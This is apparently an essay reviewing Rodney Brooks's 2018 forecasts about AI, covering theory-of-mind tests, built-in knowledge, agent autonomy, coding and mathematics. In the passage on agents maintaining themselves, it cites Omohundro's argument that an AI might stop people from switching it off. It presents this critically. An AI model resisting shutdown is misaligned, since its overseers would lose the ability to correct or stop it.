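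Evidence from the next two years was mixed. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on a range of such tasks, and another in which it matched adults at reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. But when researchers searched for stories that were especially hard for models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%.

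More recent work has tested whether models that can identify a person's beliefs also use them to predict behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used SimpleToM, a set of short stories. In one, a shopper takes a can of crisps to the checkout without knowing they are mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly identified what characters did or didn't know 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do next only 28.9% of the time.

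Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model was probably predicting behaviour from the facts of the story, as if the shopper could see the mould. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2%, so it could connect state of mind to behaviour but often failed to without a reminder.

Ackerman tested 28 models, including much stronger ones, in a text game. The player and a teammate watch people move objects between containers, and either of them may leave the room and miss something. At the end of a round, someone has to name the contents of a container. The player can tell that person something, ask for information or do nothing. The player loses half a point for telling or asking, so telling a teammate something they already know wastes points.

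When models had to act without first writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. A group of more capable models correctly identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. But when they had to choose an action based on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they were right only 64.3% of the time on average. A typical mistake was to tell teammates things they already believed correctly. The best models were close to perfect when they could reason first.

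Without reasoning, all the models struggled when the player was the one who might have missed something. The best models overcame this difficulty too when they could reason first. According to Ackerman, children develop a similar awareness of their own ignorance only after the age of five. Brooks did not require machines to think as people do, so the results with reasoning are the fairer measure of his goal. By that measure, the best models can handle simple beliefs in a written story at least as well as an eight-year-old.

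### Understanding or pattern matching

Critics argue that models may pass false-belief tests by imitation. Novels are full of people acting on false beliefs, and the training data probably includes the standard tests. Ullman's transparent-bag test supports this view, because the model apparently matched the story to a familiar kind and gave the usual answer.

Ackerman's game makes simple imitation less likely because its rules are new. He also varied the stories. Among models that could do the task without reasoning, extra events that changed nobody's beliefs had little effect on accuracy, but extra changes in what someone knew or believed lowered it. One would expect this if the models were keeping track of beliefs.

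In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal components of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. They copied the output of one component at a time from one story into another and measured how the model's answer changed. Some components in the middle layers responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world. Others in later layers then retrieved either the object's old location or its new one.

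Many of the same middle components did this job in stories about an out-of-date photograph, and in Python code where a copy of a list keeps its old values. The researchers could use the signal from the photograph stories to change the model's answers about beliefs, and it worked slightly better than the signal from the belief stories.

The Python task has no characters or plot, so memorised stories cannot explain this result. The model has a general method for detecting outdated records, which it also applies to people. Human brains seem to work differently, because one region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. That difference does not matter by Brooks's standard. A more serious limitation is that this method cannot determine what someone wants, or whether she would welcome being told that her belief is out of date.

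### Helping without being asked

Brooks also expects an eight-year-old to work out what people want by watching them, and to help without being asked. He writes that people do this all the time, even for strangers, by pointing and saying "over there". Some of this ability develops very early. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that many 18-month-olds would pick up an object that an adult had dropped and was reaching for.

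False-belief stories leave out most of this work, because the text already says who saw what. In a real kitchen, an assistant with a camera would have to notice that a woman was out of the room when someone moved her keys, recognise that she was looking for them, and decide to speak. The tone-of-voice results are not encouraging, because the systems could recognise a caller's distress when asked about it but otherwise did nothing about it. Models that told teammates things the teammates already knew made the opposite mistake, which would be very annoying in an assistant that did it all day. A good test would have to count unnecessary interruptions as well as missed chances to help.

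In January 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2050 no robot would have "any real idea" of people's existence in the way that a six-year-old does. He left this forecast unchanged in mid-2026. Six is younger than eight, so he presumably does not expect robots to meet his goal of understanding people like an eight-year-old before then either. The forecast covers only robots, so an assistant without a body could meet the goal without proving him wrong. Like the goals, the forecast will be hard to judge because he does not say what would count as a real idea.

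## Was Brooks right about the route to general AI?

Brooks's essay also advises researchers who want to reach human-level AI to build some knowledge into their machines, give them an ongoing existence of their own, and master the child-level abilities along the way. The field mostly trained ever larger networks with little built-in knowledge instead. These networks became expert at programming and mathematics while robots still lacked the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks's advice holds up better for robots that have to work among people.

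### The case for built-in modules

Brooks's main example is colour constancy, which two-year-olds already have. In Part III of the essay, he describes how a few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign led a vision system for self-driving cars to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and American speed limit signs are white. But a red sign may not produce red pixels in a camera image. The human visual system works out the colour from shadows, neighbouring surfaces and knowledge of what colour the object should be.

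Brooks argues that a network is unlikely to learn these calculations on its own, because nobody labels the true colour of every patch in its training pictures. Evolution built them into animals, and he thinks engineers would make faster progress by building them into machines.

He borrows a list of ten such modules from the psychologist Gary Marcus. One is the distinction between types and tokens, which lets someone tell mugs in general from the particular mug she left by the sink. Another is operations over variables, which are rules that work on any input, as doubling works on a number one has never seen before. The list also includes translational invariance, which lets someone recognize a cat wherever it appears in a picture.

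Brooks asks people who want machines to learn everything from examples whether they would like the tax office to calculate their bill with a spreadsheet or with a neural network trained on millions of spreadsheets.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Eight months later Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, argued the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds them back, and that general methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake such systems. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human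 vocal tract. Sutton said designers should not build in space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which cover a good part of Marcus's list.

Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people had put their intelligence into all these systems, only in different places. The image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, so their designers had built in a way to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. People also designed each network and labelled its training pictures. Brooks also objected to how much electricity and money such systems required. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

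The evidence from LLMs mostly supports Sutton. Their designers supplied no modules for objects, causes or other people's minds, yet the models learned to answer questions about all three. Evidence from image recognition also supports him. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network with very little built-in translational invariance. It did worse than convolutional networks after learning from about a million pictures, but better after learning from 300 million, and it needed less computation to train. Brooks had expected that making a network learn this property would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

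Brooks was right that human design would not go away. People still choose a model's architecture, select its data and decide what to reward. He was also right that the method would be expensive. In his January 2026 scorecard, he put the cost of training a new LLM at billions of dollars. That cost limits who can afford the method, but it doesn't refute Sutton's claim that the method works.

Developers have settled the spreadsheet question much as Brooks would have liked. A chatbot that has to add up a long column of figures can write a short program and run it. This differs from the innate modules he had in mind, such as colour constancy, which affects everything a person sees. The model instead learned in training when to use such a tool.

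Brooks now puts more emphasis on controls around the model. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, from 2025, he predicted that LLMs would need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He had learned this when he first used ChatGPT, to help move a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, and it gave him detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist. By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants and cited it as an example of boxing in. The underlying models had also improved by then, so the example does not show how much the controls contributed.

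The case for modules is still unsettled in robotics. Brooks ridicules companies that train models on video games to learn how the physical world behaves, because programmers have already written the geometry and physics into the games. He suggests reading the source code instead. Reading the code would help the companies understand the game, but they hope the models will apply what they learn in real kitchens, where there is no source code to read. Even the best vision models still fail some questions about colour that adults find easy, but Brooks offers no evidence that a built-in module would fix this.

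### AlphaGo's 200 engineers

Brooks wrote that "the very first thing we need" is programs that can look after themselves. The AI systems of 2018 were transactional, meaning that people ran them when they wanted something. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Brooks recalled a remark that AlphaGo had the support of 200 engineers, while Lee had a cup of coffee. The engineers found computers for AlphaGo to run on, entered Lee's moves, placed its stones on the board and restarted it when necessary. Lee depended on other people too, but he could have found another cup of coffee by himself.

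A Roomba already does a little of what Brooks wanted, since it returns to its charger when its battery runs low and alerts its owner when it gets stuck. He wanted AI agents to do far more to maintain themselves. Even agents without bodies would have to understand the cloud they run in and ensure that they continued to exist. Many safety researchers would object to that last requirement. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, which could include stopping people from switching it off. A home robot should recharge itself, but its owner must still be able to turn it off.

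Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2018. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR estimated the "time horizon" of current models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

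Everyday work is less neatly defined. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task-length estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data.

Even a very long time horizon would not give an agent an ongoing existence. An agent may finish a 27-hour task in much less time, and it then stops until someone gives it another. People still pay for its computers and repair them.

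Brooks's point about hidden helpers also applies to robots in daily use. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat junctions without working lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

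In January 2018 Brooks forecast that no AI system would have an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" before 2030. He explained only that no day would repeat another, and said the rest would need a whole new blog post. The forecast was still open in July 2026. Chatbots with memory carry some things over from one day to the next, but a mouse also feeds itself, avoids danger and learns from what happens to it. One test would be to give an agent a budget and a rented server, leave it alone for a year, and see whether it was still running and had become better at its work.

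AI has advanced a long way without this supposed first step. The advice is much stronger for the eldercare worker, because a robot that spends ten years with someone should notice when she begins to walk more slowly.

### "Not even in the same galaxy"

Part III of the essay is weakest on programming. Brooks admitted that he was "having a little fun" there, partly by teasing people who feared that an AI would rewrite its own code and become superintelligent. He judged that AI able to read, debug, improve and write programs was as far away as it could be, "not even in the same galaxy".

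He supported this with two pieces of code. The first was a one-line routine, which he sent to two experienced colleagues after removing every meaningful name. One guessed that it walked along a chain of linked items, and the other worked out that it reversed the chain. The second was a short function from TextEdit, the Mac's simple text editor. Brooks studied it for a few minutes and inferred, among other things, that the comment at the top was slightly misleading. He guaranteed that no AI program could do the same, reasoning that if one could, every programmer would already have it.

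That was a fair description of 2018 but a very poor estimate of the distance. Coding models now explain functions like these routinely. (Brooks published his answers, so a proper test would need fresh code.)

They can also handle whole programs. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted to prevent a class of memory errors that his team had been fixing one at a time (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). A Russian Linux site also summarised the project (*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust*, 2026). Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. One agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, but the team later found 19 faults that the old version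 did not have, and said it had fixed them. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year.

Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in how the rewrite is seen. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the team had still not issued a regular release of the new version by 27 July. The backlog of proposed changes from Bun's automated account had also grown, from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475. These are reasons to doubt that the job was finished in 11 days, but Anthropic was already using the translated code in one of its own products. The task also suited AI unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do.

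Mathematics has moved even further. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brooks had observed in Part III that mathematicians leave countless steps out of their published proofs and rely on readers to fill them in. Alpöge and Claude had to supply every step because Lean doesn't allow such gaps.

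Brooks was also "supremely confident" that an AI program would need more than fifty years, until after 2068, to fulfil the requirements for an MIT degree, even without the compulsory swimming test. Current models could probably pass most of the written exams, so his prediction now depends mainly on the laboratory work.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He wrote that computers could play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. The usual explanation, which Poggio gave, is that evolution has had far longer to refine perception than reasoning.

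The paradox still describes robot hands well, but it is less accurate for some other things that children find easy. Machines now recognise most everyday objects and talk fluently, and they learned to do so before they became expert at mathematics. The availability of data and quick, reliable feedback seems to explain this order better than evolution does. The internet is full of text and pictures, but there is no comparable record of what fingers feel. A computer can also check a program or a proof automatically, so a model can train on millions of attempts.

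AI models also lag on work that is hard to check, even when it isn't physical. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Brooks called the four children's abilities "crucial" for AGI. The best argument for this is that adult skills depend on them. He wrote, for example, that programmers use spatial models and mental simulation to think about code. Many people probably do, but Claude translated Bun's code without ever having handled an object. Language did have to come before programming, so Brooks was right to include it. Dexterity wasn't necessary, since Brooks's own services logistics planner is a general agent with no hands.

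Expert programming may even be a quicker way to reach the children's abilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version. If it is roughly right, researchers who worked on code first now have a tool that could help them with robots, though they would still need to build better hands and test them on real shoelaces.

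All this counts against the four goals as an order of work. They are still as good a description of what a household robot needs, because being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not enable a robot to help someone out of the bath.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has reviewed his January 2018 forecasts every year. In January 2026 he concluded that they had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July, before their dates arrived, he declared seven more correct, including his forecast that no robot would give old people physical help with several tasks before 2028. He was sometimes strict with himself. In judging his forecast that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he agreed to count taxis that get help from remote staff, which made the forecast easier to disprove.

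But many of the forecasts say only that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so they can be wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when 2032 and 2036 arrive.

The scorecard also leaves out the areas where he underestimated AI most. Its section on robotics and AI has 14 forecasts, on subjects such as robot hands, parcel delivery and press coverage of deep learning, but none on programming or mathematics. His remarks about code and the MIT degree appeared in the essay six months later, so the yearly reviews do not score them.

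Brooks's most successful AI prediction was that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the basic idea. He counts LLMs as fulfilling it, since they became famous in 2023 and grew out of a paper from June 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. He was also generous to count them as "beyond deep learning", because they are a form of it.

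### Four time scales

In his August 2026 essay, Brooks gives a more general reason for caution. He thinks people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. Research takes ten to twenty years, while hype can appear within months. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. For example, Linux began in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

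The distinction is useful because it explains how a robot can succeed in a laboratory years before anyone can buy it. But Linux worked long before Microsoft adopted it, so slow adoption is not evidence that a technology does not work. If businesses take until 2045 to reorganise around AI programmers, Brooks may be right about deployment but will still have been wrong about when those programmers would arrive.

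The four time scales also don't rule out sudden progress. Brooks describes a "gold rush" after a research idea matures, when major improvements arrive about every six months. Language models have been in one for several years. He doesn't give a way to predict when the next one will start, so we can't use his time scales to determine whether a gold rush in robot hands is still decades away or about to begin. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be shortening the cycles, Brooks replied that people had believed "this time is different" in every one of his examples. That is a good reason to ask for evidence that this time is different, and in programming there now is some.
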